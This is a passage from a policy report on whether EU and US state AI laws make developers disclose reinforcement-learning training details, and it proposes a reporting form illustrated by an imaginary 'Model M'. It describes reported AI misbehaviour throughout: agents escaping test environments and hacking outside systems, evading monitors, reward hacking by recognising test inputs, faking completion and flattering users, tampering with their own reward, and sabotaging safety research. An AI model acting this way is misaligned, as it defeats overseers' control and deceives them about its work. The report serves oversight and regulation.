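None of these reporting measures mentions a training horizon, but an official could try to raise the subject through Appendix 1.3, which lists potential sources of systemic risk. Its capabilities list includes "long-horizon planning, forecasting, or strategising", and its list of propensities, meaning a model's tendencies, includes "goal-pursuing" and harmful resistance to having its goals changed.

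Every signatory must assess the risk of loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. A model that plans far ahead and pursues its own goals is a plausible route to loss of control, and long training horizons may favour such planning. One could therefore argue that a provider that ignores its training horizons has not analysed the risk properly, and that the AI Office could request them as evidence of whether the provider had met its duty. The Code's recitals help this argument because they call for the Code to be read in light of its purpose and for precaution where the science is incomplete.

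This reading has several weak points. Appendix 1.3 describes a model's traits and the circumstances of its use, not what in training produces those traits. A provider can therefore answer a question about long-horizon planning with test results and never mention episodes. The Code's requirement to analyse risk sources applies to the further risks that signatories identify, not to the four that the Code specifies in advance, which include loss of control. The Code also puts "goal-pursuing" in quotation marks and does not define it in the glossary. Finally, the evidence linking horizons to goals is weak, which makes it hard to call the figures necessary.

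This reading justifies asking one provider how it took horizons into account in its risk analysis, but it is too weak to support a standing duty on all providers to report horizons in a fixed format. That duty would need explicit wording.

### The power to ask for more

The AI Office can request information beyond the Form and the Model Report. *Article 91* of the Act allows the European Commission to request a provider's documentation or "any additional information that is necessary" for assessing whether the provider complies with the Act. The provider "shall supply the information requested". The Commission can therefore already ask about rewards, environments or horizons, as long as it can connect the question to a duty in the Act.

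The power to request information is a limited substitute for a reporting rule. Officials must specify the information they want in each request, so they need to know in advance what to ask for. The answers arrive one company at a time and in whatever units the company uses, which makes them hard to compare. The European Commission also calls technical dialogues with providers its "first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. The AI Office has a small staff as well. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that 40 people there work on AI safety.

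*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) also lets the European Commission examine a model directly. The Commission can require access to the model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, up to the level that the provider's own employees have, and can appoint independent experts to do the work. This is far more access than an outside tester usually gets. But the regulation's examples of access do not include training logs or versions of the model saved during training. Officials could argue that employee-level access covers both. A provider could answer that the power is for evaluating the model, and that a training log is not part of the model.

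### The requests of August 2026

The Commission's enforcement powers over these models began on 2 August 2026. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers. Mondaq, a legal news site, gives 29 August, which cannot be right because two news reports described the requests on 26 August. One of them, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, quoted Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, and said the requests were sent that week.

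According to Euractiv, the Commission sent the safety requests to some developers of the most advanced models. It asked how they prevented people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they gave to outside evaluators, what they did with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitored a model after release. It sent separate requests about copyright to more than 30 companies. According to Mondaq, these companies had not published the required summaries of their training content and had not taken part in informal talks.

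No account of the requests mentions rewards, environments, episode lengths or the share of computation spent on RL. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reports a Commission spokesman as saying that the requests also concerned how companies train their models. Given what Euractiv and Mondaq report, this most likely refers to training data and copyright. Mätzler adds that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions on Article 55. Any question about RL would most likely be among these, but he does not list them.

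The August requests went to providers of models, who had to reply because Article 91 does not provide for voluntary requests. Mätzler reports that the requests were headed "Simple request for information", which caused some confusion about whether companies had to answer. The Act does have a procedure of that kind for AI systems, meaning finished products. Mondaq explains that companies may ignore such a request but risk a fine if they send a misleading reply.

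It is less clear what happens to a company that doesn't respond to a request. According to Euractiv, the Commission would first send a second request and could fine the company only if it ignored that too. Mondaq describes fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover for ignoring a request, without mentioning a second one.

### From requests to a possible investigation

The companies answered, but attention soon moved to incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed during the summer, in which some of their models got out of test environments and broke into other organisations' computers. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that by 17 October the AI Office was looking into both companies.

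According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), published on 9 November, Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the AI Office was still analysing the first replies. She said it had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions on 6 November about how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which incidents had affected Europe. The companies had reported incidents as the law requires, she said, but the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She thought the companies themselves did not always know what their agents were doing.

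Bloomberg's early December article *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* dates the questions about incidents to October, so there may have been more than one round. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*, a weaker source, reports that each company received two requests and that the replies arrived on 24 November. Bloomberg's unnamed sources expected the Commission to open formal proceedings in December or, failing that, January. Officially, the Commission had only sent requests and was assessing the replies. The reported questions concern what the agents did and whom they affected, not how the companies had trained the models involved.

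Some lawyers doubt that the Act applies to a model that is still in testing. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* partly agrees, saying that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing. But the official says the rules do apply if a model gets out and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Bloomberg's sources suggest another argument, that the break-ins show a failure to assess risks during internal research.

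How this dispute ends will affect reporting on RL, because RL takes place before release. A requirement to describe training when a model is placed on the market should be safe either way, since the Act clearly covers the model by then and the Form already covers how it was trained. The lawyers' objection would apply directly to a duty to report during an RL run, or on a model kept for internal use.

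## What US state laws ask, compared with Europe

Lawyers dispute whether Europe's rules apply to a model that is still in training. There is less doubt in California, where the state's law on advanced AI, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, applies to a company as soon as it starts to train a large enough model. New York and Illinois have since passed laws that repeat much of its wording. All three laws count computation used for RL in deciding which models they cover, but none requires a developer to report anything about that RL.

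### Which models and companies SB 53 covers

SB 53 applies to "frontier models", general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The count includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications".

Suppose a company pre-trains a model with 0.8×10²⁶ operations and then uses 0.3×10²⁶ for RL. The law applies because the total is 1.1×10²⁶, although the pre-training alone would have stayed below the threshold. Model M used 2.4×10²⁶ operations for RL and 3.6×10²⁶ for the rest of its training, and either amount alone would exceed the threshold.

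A company near SB 53's computing threshold therefore has to work out how much computation its RL used, but the law does not require it to report that figure to anyone. The law also leaves open whether the count includes generating rollouts, which takes a large part of the computation in RL.

It is unclear how the law treats a company that does RL on another firm's model. The computing power counted for a model appears to include the original training run, whoever carried it out. But the duties fall on a "frontier developer", defined as someone who has used or intends to use the threshold amount of computing power. On the most natural reading, a company that adds 0.3×10²⁶ operations of RL to another firm's 0.8×10²⁶ has a frontier model but is not a frontier developer. A company that does heavy RL on top of an existing model, as Cursor does, could therefore fall outside the law.

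The heavier duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

### The transparency report

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report on its website when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. The report has seven items: the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the release date, the languages the model supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use. Model M's developer could cover all seven in half a page without mentioning that it used RL.

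A large developer adds summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from the model, the results, how far outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its "frontier AI framework". This public document describes how the company manages catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The California Legislature listed ten subjects for the framework, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the security of unreleased weights and the use of outside assessors, but not training methods.

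The framework also affects when a developer must report again. Suppose Model M's developer gives the released model another round of RL on longer tasks. The developer must publish a new transparency report only if the result is a "substantially modified" version, and it explains in its framework how it decides that. The EU Code is firmer, since it lists further post-training as a possible reason to update the Model Report.

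An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to have safety protocols and a means of full shutdown in place before they began to train a model, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the new law, SB 53, concentrates on the deployment stage. SB 53 itself became narrower in the legislature. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the changes that its supporters accepted to meet opponents' concerns, including the removal of independent audits that would have started in 2030. An earlier version, as summarised in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), would also have made developers describe their testing procedures "in specific detail", though it too dealt with testing rather than training.

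### Risks from internal use

The part of SB 53 closest to RL covers a company's internal use of its own models. A large developer must describe in its framework how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, "including risks resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". The developer must also send a summary of any such assessment to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets and communicates in writing. The summaries are confidential. According to the committee's analysis, an earlier draft would have made these assessments public.

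RL can affect this risk. In Anthropic's experiments, models that learned to cheat in training went on to sabotage safety research. A developer that wants to know whether its model might evade oversight therefore has good reason to examine the behavior that training rewarded.

SB 53 does not oblige it to look there. The developer chooses its own method of assessment, and the Office receives only a summary. For Model M, a summary like this would probably do:

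> We assessed the risk that Model M would evade the company's monitoring while our research staff used it. In tests, the model had the opportunity to switch off or deceive the monitoring software and did neither. We judge the risk of catastrophic harm from internal use to be low.

Every sentence in the summary above could be true of a model that had behaved badly for weeks in the middle of its RL run. In one test, the released version of o3 misbehaved far less than o3 had during RL, and a summary based on the released version would look much like the one above. The Office would have no reason to ask about the model's earlier behavior. SB 53 also gives it no power to demand more information, whereas the European Commission has that power under Article 91.

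The law also does not define "internal use". Engineers who write code with Model M are plainly using it. It is less obvious that a model is in use while it works through training tasks, even though it may be running thousands of commands on the company's computers. A developer could therefore reasonably leave RL episodes out of its assessment, but an official could also reasonably object.

The duty still has one advantage over the European documents because it applies before a model is released. A company that finished Model M and kept it for its own researchers would have to send California a summary of any risk assessment it made. A rule meant to cover RL before release could build on this clause.

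Incident reports are another possible route. A frontier developer has 15 days to tell the Office about a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours to tell a suitable authority if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Most kinds of incident on the list involve actual harm, but one only requires that a model use deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour are exempt, but ordinary training tasks are not, so the developer would have to report Model M for hiding its actions from a monitor during an RL episode if the case was serious enough. The developer must report the date, why the event qualifies, a short description and whether internal use was involved. The EU Code also requires an analysis of the causes.

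### False statements and penalties

SB 53 forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

This ban would cover some claims about RL. For example, a developer might write that it reads its models' chains of thought to catch dangerous plans, and that no grader saw them in training. If a grader did see them, the developer has made a false statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. But a developer that believed the claim on reasonable grounds has a defence, and OpenAI learned of its own mistake only when it searched its past training runs. A developer that writes nothing about its graders has even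 less legal risk, because the ban does not require it to make any statement about them.

California's SB 53 lets the state fine large developers up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. A smaller frontier developer that publishes a false statement also breaks the law, but SB 53 sets no fine for it. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum fine for one violation is 0.2% of that revenue, and for the biggest developers the share is far smaller. An earlier draft set the maximum at $10 million, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

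A large developer can also be fined for failing to follow its own framework. This makes the framework enforceable, but it also discourages detail. If Model M's developer promises to check every RL environment for exploitable tests before using it, one unchecked environment is a violation, whereas it is hard to see what would violate a promise of "appropriate quality controls in training".

Employees could reveal what the reports leave out. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the Attorney General about a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. An engineer who builds coding environments and notices that the model cheats in a third of them may not be covered. California's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report violations, but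 leaving a reward out of a report is not a violation if no law requires companies to include it.

### New York's power to add questions

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the first version imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". In March 2026 she signed the amendments, which brought the act into line with California's law.

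The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, has the same 10²⁶ threshold as California's law, with RL included in the count. It also requires the same seven items in the transparency report and the same four summaries from large developers. It does not require developers to describe training. Most of the differences make it stricter. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident. Large developers need the regulator's agreement to change the schedule for their internal-use summaries, whereas in California they only have to give notice. Fines for large developers rise to $3 million for repeat violations.

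New York's regulator is a new office in the Department of Financial Services, and its rulemaking power is the most promising way to add RL reporting requirements under any of these laws. If the office decides that it would help safety and transparency, it may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements", so officials could try to add questions about rewards or episode lengths by regulation. California has no similar power. Its Department of Technology makes yearly recommendations about the definitions of frontier models and developers, and any change needs a new act of the legislature.

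A developer could argue against such a regulation on three grounds. The examples in the clause are information after an incident, plans and protocols for sharing, and copies of frameworks, none of which resembles a list of reward sources. The office "may consider" new requirements, which is weaker than a plain power to impose them. Hochul's complaint about vague obligations also suggests that the state did not want an open-ended regime. But the list of examples is expressly not exhaustive, and the preceding sentence authorises the office to make rules to implement the act. Her complaint also supports asking precise questions. A regulation that required four defined figures would be easier to defend than one that required "information about training", which would invite a challenge.

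The act also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement every two years, or sooner after a material change, with whatever information the office asks for. The contents it lists are names, addresses, owners and contacts, so the statements are essentially a company register. A question about training horizons would look out of place there, and the two-year cycle is too slow for models that change every few months.

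### Independent audits in Illinois

Illinois became the third state with such a law in July 2026. Its law goes further than the others by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Most of the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits begin a year later (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

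The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the text before the final stages of the bill's passage, also counts RL towards the threshold. It requires the same contents in the transparency report, except that a large developer must provide its summaries in a machine-readable format. None of the required contents concern training.

The auditor has access to all reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer published. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking. The auditor reports on whether the developer substantially complied with the act's section on frameworks and reports, explains any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls. The developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days.

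The audit checks whether the company did what the act and its own framework require, which is a narrower job than finding out what a model has learned to pursue. If Model M's framework promises to test every environment for loopholes, the auditor can ask for the test records, which may describe the rewards in great detail. Without that promise, the training logs are probably not "reasonably necessary", and the developer can decline to show them. So the audit covers RL only as far as the developer's own promises do, and the fines in Illinois, also up to $3 million for repeat violations, give the developer the same reason as in California to promise little.

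A modest amendment to the act would change this by requiring developers to keep a record of reward sources, environments, episode lengths and the computing power used for RL. The yearly audit would then cover that record automatically, and the public report would not have to contain any of it.

### California's laws on auditors

In September 2026 California passed two laws about AI auditors. The first, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set requirements for "independent verification organizations", which are auditors the agency has recognised as competent to assess the risks of AI systems. Each one will report yearly on its own standards and methods. The act expressly does not require any developer to hire one, and the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the act, calls the framework voluntary.

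The second, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors by 2029 and bars unregistered people from selling the audits it covers, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors may not take a job with a company while auditing it, and they must avoid financial ties that could affect their judgement.

Neither law adds a duty to report on training, so their effect on RL reporting would be indirect. SB 813 directs the agency to judge auditors by how they assess a system "in operation", which suggests that audits need not cover training records. However, it also provides for working groups of AI engineers and safety experts to help identify standards, and those groups could decide that a competent assessment includes examining the rewards. A developer that wanted a credible audit, or needed one for Illinois, might then hire an auditor who works to that standard. This is several steps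 away from a requirement, and the first step is due in 2028.

### Federal reporting before 2025

The US measure that came closest to covering training was federal and is no longer in force. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry. The order directed the Commerce Department to make companies report when they were developing, or intended to develop, the most powerful models. The interim threshold was 10²⁶ operations, which California later adopted. Companies were to report their ongoing and planned training activities, who held the model weights and how they protected them, and the results of tests in which experts tried to make the model do harm.

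In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule that would have required a company to notify it every quarter if the company was carrying out such a training run or planned one within six months. The company would then have had 30 days to answer the Bureau's questions. The proposal did not mention rewards or episode lengths, but the Bureau could have asked about RL without changing the rule, because it would have written the questions itself and they could cover training activities and the safety and reliability of the models.

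The rule was still a proposal when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. A new president can end reporting duties that rest on an executive order, which is a good reason to put them in a statute.

State statutes face a different federal threat. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*, Trump issued an executive order aimed at limiting state regulation of AI shortly before New York enacted the RAISE Act. An executive order does not cancel a state law by itself, and Illinois and California both passed further laws in the following months. An act of Congress could override all of these laws, along with any questions about RL that New York's office had written. SB 53 provides that it does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

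### The gap

| | EU Model Documentation Form | EU Model Report | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward sources | No specific question; a general description of training includes what the model is "designed to optimise for" | No specific question; a high-level description of the training method | Nothing |
| Environments | Possibly under the items on data, if the developer counts them as data | Possibly in the description of the method, or in the six-month plan | Nothing |
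| Horizon | Nothing | Nothing on training; long-horizon planning appears only as a possible source of risk | Nothing |
| RL compute share | One total for all training, with no separate figure for RL | Nothing | No figure; RL counts towards the 10²⁶ threshold |
| Recipient | AI Office and national authorities | AI Office | The public for the transparency report; a state agency for internal-use summaries |
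| Timing | Ready at release, handed over on request | By release, with updates afterwards | At release; internal-use summaries every three months or on another schedule; yearly audits in Illinois from 2028 |

No law in the table requires a developer to list its rewards, describe its environments, state its training horizon or give the share of its computing power that went into RL. In Europe a developer must at least write something about training, and an official can ask for more, whereas a developer can comply fully with the three states' laws without describing its training at all. Model M's developer could comply with all of the European and state rules without telling any government that 40% of the training was RL.

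## Writing the questions on reward sources and environments

Existing laws provide no model for questions on rewards and environments. The closest one elsewhere is the Reward Report, a form that Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* to document what an automated system optimises for.

### The Reward Report

The form has six sections:

- **System details** covers who runs the system, since when, and how to contact them.
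- **Optimization intent** covers the goal, the measurements that feed the reward, those the designer only watches, and known cases of reward hacking.
- **Institutional interface** covers whom the system affects and how they can contest its decisions.
- **Implementation** covers the technical details of the reward, the environment and the data.
- **Evaluation** covers testing.
- **System maintenance** covers when the designer will revisit the report, and includes a log of changes.

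Gilbert and colleagues had in mind systems whose effects keep changing after release, because the systems learn from their users or because people adapt to them. One of their examples is route-finding apps, which helped clog the streets of Los Gatos, California, by sending drivers through the town. The log of changes is the main novelty, because existing documents, such as the "model cards" that describe a finished model, cover only a single moment. An earlier white paper, *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), presents the form as a tool for regulators as well as designers.

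The worked cases are MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind; MovieLens, which recommends films; Project Flow, which controls traffic; and BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in 2022. BlenderBot is the closest to today's language models. Gilbert and colleagues wrote its report from Meta's publications and correspondence with its designers, but the report still lacks the information an auditor would most want. It lists users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes as a performance measure, along with the reasons users could pick for a bad vote. Under "Reward details", however, it describes the reward as "based on minimizing safety risk", without explaining how the votes and the safety checks fit together. The entry for the environment is one line about personal computers, and the fields for how the reward was measured and for engineering tricks are blank.

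Few others seem to have taken up the form. Lambert writes in *Deep RL Course documentation* that the companies concerned are largely unregulated, "so the burden of documentation falls on the public", and invites volunteers to write reports on GitHub. The project is advertising for interns, and according to its site, Reward Reports, many questions remain about which uses of RL the form suits. Academics have cited the form, for instance in *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023), but no leading developer appears to have filled one in for its flagship model.

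The form has three problems when applied to a language model. It assumes one reward function and one environment, whereas Xiaomi's training drew on at least five kinds of task with different rewards. It has no question about whether graders can read the model's private reasoning. Every answer is free text, which makes two companies' reports hard to compare. Much of the rest concerns the effects of a deployed system and could be left out of a rule about training. Four of its ideas are worth keeping: the measurements a designer uses for tuning but leaves out of the reward, how several scores are combined into one, known reward hacks, and the log of changes.

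### One line for each environment, group or model

A rule asking for one line per environment would produce a poor report, because developers do not count environments alike. According to Barber and Denain, a coding environment commonly holds a single task, because setting up a copy of a software project takes few resources, while one imitation of Excel can hold hundreds. Many mathematics problems need no environment. A developer with 5,000 coding tasks, each in its own environment, and one spreadsheet program with 500 tasks would file 5,001 lines, only one of them for the spreadsheet work. The list would also go out of date quickly. Anthropic still needs a list like this for its own quality control, and an auditor could draw samples from it.

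One line per model has the opposite fault, since it averages everything. Suppose a developer reports that the model cheated successfully in 0.1% of its episodes. If coding made up a tenth of the episodes and all the cheating happened there, the rate in coding was 1%, but readers couldn't tell that from the overall rate.

Between the two is the environment group, a set of environments that have the same type of task and the same reward source and that the developer reports together. Group-level figures can still hide flawed environments. If 50 of the 5,000 coding tasks have exploitable tests and the model cheats on them every time, the group's cheating rate is about 1%, the same as if the model had cheated occasionally on all the tasks. The developer should therefore also report how many environments it found to be flawed.

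A sensible rule is to require a separate entry for any group of environments that used more than 1% of the RL computation, which limits the report to 99 entries. For Model M, 1% is 2.4×10²⁴ operations. The evidence doesn't favor exactly 1%, but a 5% threshold could miss important groups, since cybersecurity made up only 4% of Xiaomi's tasks, and a 0.1% threshold would allow almost a thousand entries. Environments with the same task type and reward source should count as one group, whoever built them. Otherwise, a developer could avoid a separate entry for a large group by splitting it into groups of 0.9%.

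Small groups can still matter. OpenAI's faulty grader touched 1.5% of one model's episodes, and it might as easily have touched 0.5%. In Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company describes training a model on just 80 of its real environments, all of which it knew to be open to cheating. In simulated tests, that model broke out of its test environment and tampered with its own reward. The experiment used nothing but bad environments at that stage, so it does not show that 80 among thousands would do the same, but it is a reason not to let size decide everything. Three kinds of group should appear however small they are:

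- groups in which a grader could read the model's private reasoning
- groups in which the model practised breaking into computer systems
- groups in which the developer found successful cheating in more than 1% of episodes

All other small groups can share one line that gives their combined share.

Some rewards don't belong to any group. A penalty for long answers might apply to every task, and Cursor's penalty for unfinished to-do items applied to all its coding work. These rewards need a short, separate list with no reporting threshold, since a reward for style takes almost no computing power. OpenAI's goblins came from a reward for one personality, and an entry that read "conversation, preference model" would have hidden that reward.

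### The questions for each group

| Field | Question | Form of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Share | What share of RL computation did the group use? | Percentage |
| Task type | What did the model have to do? | A category from a fixed list and two sentences |
| Tools and network access | Which tools could the model use? Could it reach the internet or any live system? | Intended access, actual access, and how the developer checked |
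| Reward source | Did the score come from a test, a reference answer, a person, a model trained on human preferences, or an AI model following written criteria? | One or more from the list |
| Result or steps | Did the score depend on the end result, the steps, or both? | One choice, and what the grader saw |
| Builder | Who built the environments and graders? | Share from the developer, from each seller and from public sources |
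| Private reasoning | In what share of episodes could any grader read the model's private reasoning? | Percentage, dates, and how the developer checked |
| Combination | How did several scores become one? | Formula, and how much each part varied |
| Known reward hacks | Which hacks did the developer find, how often did each succeed, and what did the developer do? | List with percentages, number of flawed environments, and method of detection |
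| Changes | What did the developer add, remove, reweight or pause during training? | Dated log with reasons |

A fixed list of task types looks feasible. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a survey of research on RL environments, sorted about 2,200 papers by features such as the actions available to the model, the form of the reward and the subject area. People labelled the 200 or so most influential papers, and a language model labelled the rest. However, environments in published research are tidier than those in commercial training, and a list would need an "other" category and regular revision.

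The question about private reasoning is about what happened in training, not what the company intended. In December 2025 Anthropic (2025) added a paragraph to the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the document that describes the model's testing, to clarify that it had continued its practice of not training on the chain of thought. The following spring it found that a fraction of its runs had accidentally trained on it. According to Redwood Research, Claude Mythos Preview was at least the second independent case. If Anthropic had been asked only about its policy, it would have sincerely answered "no" throughout. To report a percentage and a method of checking, someone has to look at the logs.

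The question on network access should also ask what access the environment actually allowed. In cybersecurity tests of several Claude models, the model was told that it had no internet connection, but a configuration error had left one open. An RL training environment can have the same fault, and the answer "none intended" would be true but wouldn't reveal it.

Developers can count hacks at scale. After its incidents, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts, including some from RL environments, for signs of internet access, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first pass flagged. An earlier, narrower search had missed a set of transcripts that contained another incident. A reported frequency of hacks therefore means little unless the developer also describes how it searched for them. It also matters who judges the results, since Anthropic found that its human reviewers had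 sometimes dismissed correct warnings about an environment as false alarms.

### Model M's answers

Model M's RL falls into four groups. The details below are as imaginary as the model.

| Field | Coding | Computer use | Mathematics | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of RL computation | 40% | 25% | 20% | 15% |
| Task type | Repair faults in software projects | Complete orders and forms on replica websites | Solve problems that have one answer | Answer users' questions and requests |
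| Tools and network access | Command line and file editor; no internet, checked weekly | Browser; replica sites only, checked weekly | None | None |
| Reward source | Hidden tests | Program that inspects the final state of the site | Reference answer | Model trained on human preferences |
| Result or steps | Result | Result | Result | Result (the finished answer) |
| Builder | 70% two sellers, 30% developer | One seller | Public sources | Developer |
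| Private reasoning seen by graders | 0% | 0% | 0% | 3% of episodes, through an error found after training |
| Combination | Single score | Single score | Single score | Preference score minus a penalty for length |
| Known reward hacks | Wrote code that recognised the test inputs: 1.2% of episodes, 0.1% after the developer rewrote the tests in 60 environments | Changed an order's status label without placing the order: 0.4%; developer corrected the checker | Listed several answers, of which one matched: 0.2%; developer now accepts only one | Flattered the user; no frequency available; developer retrained the preference model |
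| Changes | Harder tasks added halfway | Group added after the first quarter of RL | Share reduced halfway | Preference model replaced once |

A reader learns from this that programs checked the results in 85% of the RL computation and that no group rewarded the steps. Coding took 9.6×10²⁵ operations, which is 40% of the RL and 16% of all Model M's training. The hacks suggest testing whether the finished model hard-codes answers when it can guess the checks, marks unfinished work as finished, or flatters. The 3% of conversation episodes in which graders had access to the reasoning are also worth pursuing. If all conversation episodes used about the same computation, that access affected 0.45% of the RL, or about 1.1×10²⁴ operations. If the developer had reported those episodes as a separate group, a 1% threshold alone would have hidden them.

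The shares of computation do not measure how much each group influenced the model. Coding used twice as much computation as mathematics, but if each coding episode used twenty times as much as a mathematics episode, Model M attempted ten times as many mathematics problems as coding tasks. The table also does not show which group most affected the model's character. The conversation group is the smallest, but it is the only one that scored how the model addresses people.

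A low rate of cheating is also weak evidence that a model is disinclined to cheat. *Section 4a*, part of a third-party summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model attempted reward hacks in about 0.05% of training episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%. On coding problems designed to be impossible, the same model cheated 37.5% of the time when nothing in its instructions discouraged it. The training rates can be much lower because most training tasks can be solved honestly and because those rates include only what the monitors caught. Model M's 0.1% might mean that the model was no longer inclined to exploit tests, or only that the developer had rewritten the tests the model had learned to exploit.

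Finally, the reader cannot trace a behaviour back to a group. Anthropic tried this with full access to its own records. After Claude Mythos 5 attacked real systems while insisting, against the evidence, that they were simulated, the company searched its models and training data back to the Claude 4 series for the origin of this biased reasoning. It found examples in RL transcripts, but they did not become more common during training, and it could not identify a single root cause. A regulator with a ten-line table will not do better, but can use the table to choose what to test and what to ask next.

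### Mixed rewards

Most of Model M's groups are easier to report because each has only one score. A reward like Xiaomi's, which multiplies a test result by other scores, covers both the result and the steps. A developer using such a reward should report both instead of choosing the larger part, and should group those tasks separately from coding tasks scored by tests alone.

The formula is necessary, but a reader can misjudge it. Suppose a coding reward is

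score = 0.9 × tests + 0.1 × style

where the tests give 0 or 1 and an AI grader rates style between 0 and 1. Style looks like a minor matter. Now take a task on which all 16 rollouts pass, half with a style rating of 0.8 and half with 0.2. Their scores are 0.98 and 0.92, the average is 0.95, and the advantages are +0.03 and −0.03. Everything the model learns from this task is about style. With tests alone, the task would teach it nothing. As a model improves and passes more of its tests, the part with the 10% weight does a growing share of the teaching. This is why the question on combination also requires the developer to state how much each part varied between attempts at the same task. That takes a little extra logging, since the software already has every score.

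### Bought-in environments

Only the developer can fill in the form for environments it has bought, since the sellers often cannot see how their customers use them. The developer ran the tests and holds the rollouts, so it can count the hacks even though it did not write the tests. It may not know how the seller made the tasks, so an honest entry would describe the developer's own checks before use. Those checks matter because, as one researcher told Barber and Denain, website clones are often buggy and many bad environments are in circulation.

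Reporting the seller's name would also help a regulator find flaws that affect several developers. Two founders told Barber and Denain that an exclusive deal costs roughly four to five times as much as a non-exclusive one, so developers have a strong incentive to buy what their competitors buy. If one developer discovers that a seller's replica shop can be tricked, the same flaw may be in another developer's training. A regulator that receives product names from both could notice this, but neither company could on its own. Developers will object that their purchases reveal their priorities. That is a fair reason to leave the names out of any public version, but a weak reason to withhold them from a regulator.

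Developers sometimes buy an environment for one purpose and use it for another. For example, they can keep the successful rollouts and train a model to imitate them through supervised fine-tuning, so the reward shapes the model without any RL. A developer that does this with a reported group should record it in the log of changes, because the model would be trained to imitate any hack the grader missed.

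### AI graders with written criteria

An AI grader is harder to report than a unit test because the reward has two parts, the criteria and the model that interprets them. Suppose Model M's developer added a group in which the model writes business reports and an older model scores them against ten criteria, including "the report is honest about its uncertainty". A useful entry would name the grading model and its version, give the criteria or an accurate summary of them, and state how often the grader agreed with people on a sample of reports. A loosely written rule would also allow an entry that contained only "AI grader, quality of report".

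The criteria matter because models learn to satisfy them as written, not necessarily as intended. During the RL of Mythos Preview, Anthropic noticed the model gaming a reward meant to encourage honesty by adding excessive disclaimers and caveats. The model had also started to write notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. An auditor who knew only that the company rewarded honesty would expect an honest model, but one who had read the criterion could guess that excessive caveats were an easy way to meet it and look for them.

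AI graders also make it harder to tell whether a reward is for the result or the steps. A grader that receives the whole record of an episode may mark a report down for a careless search halfway through, even if its criteria mention only the finished text. Developers should therefore start their answer to "result or steps" from what the grader had access to, which they can check in their software, rather than from what they meant it to judge.

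### What developers already disclose

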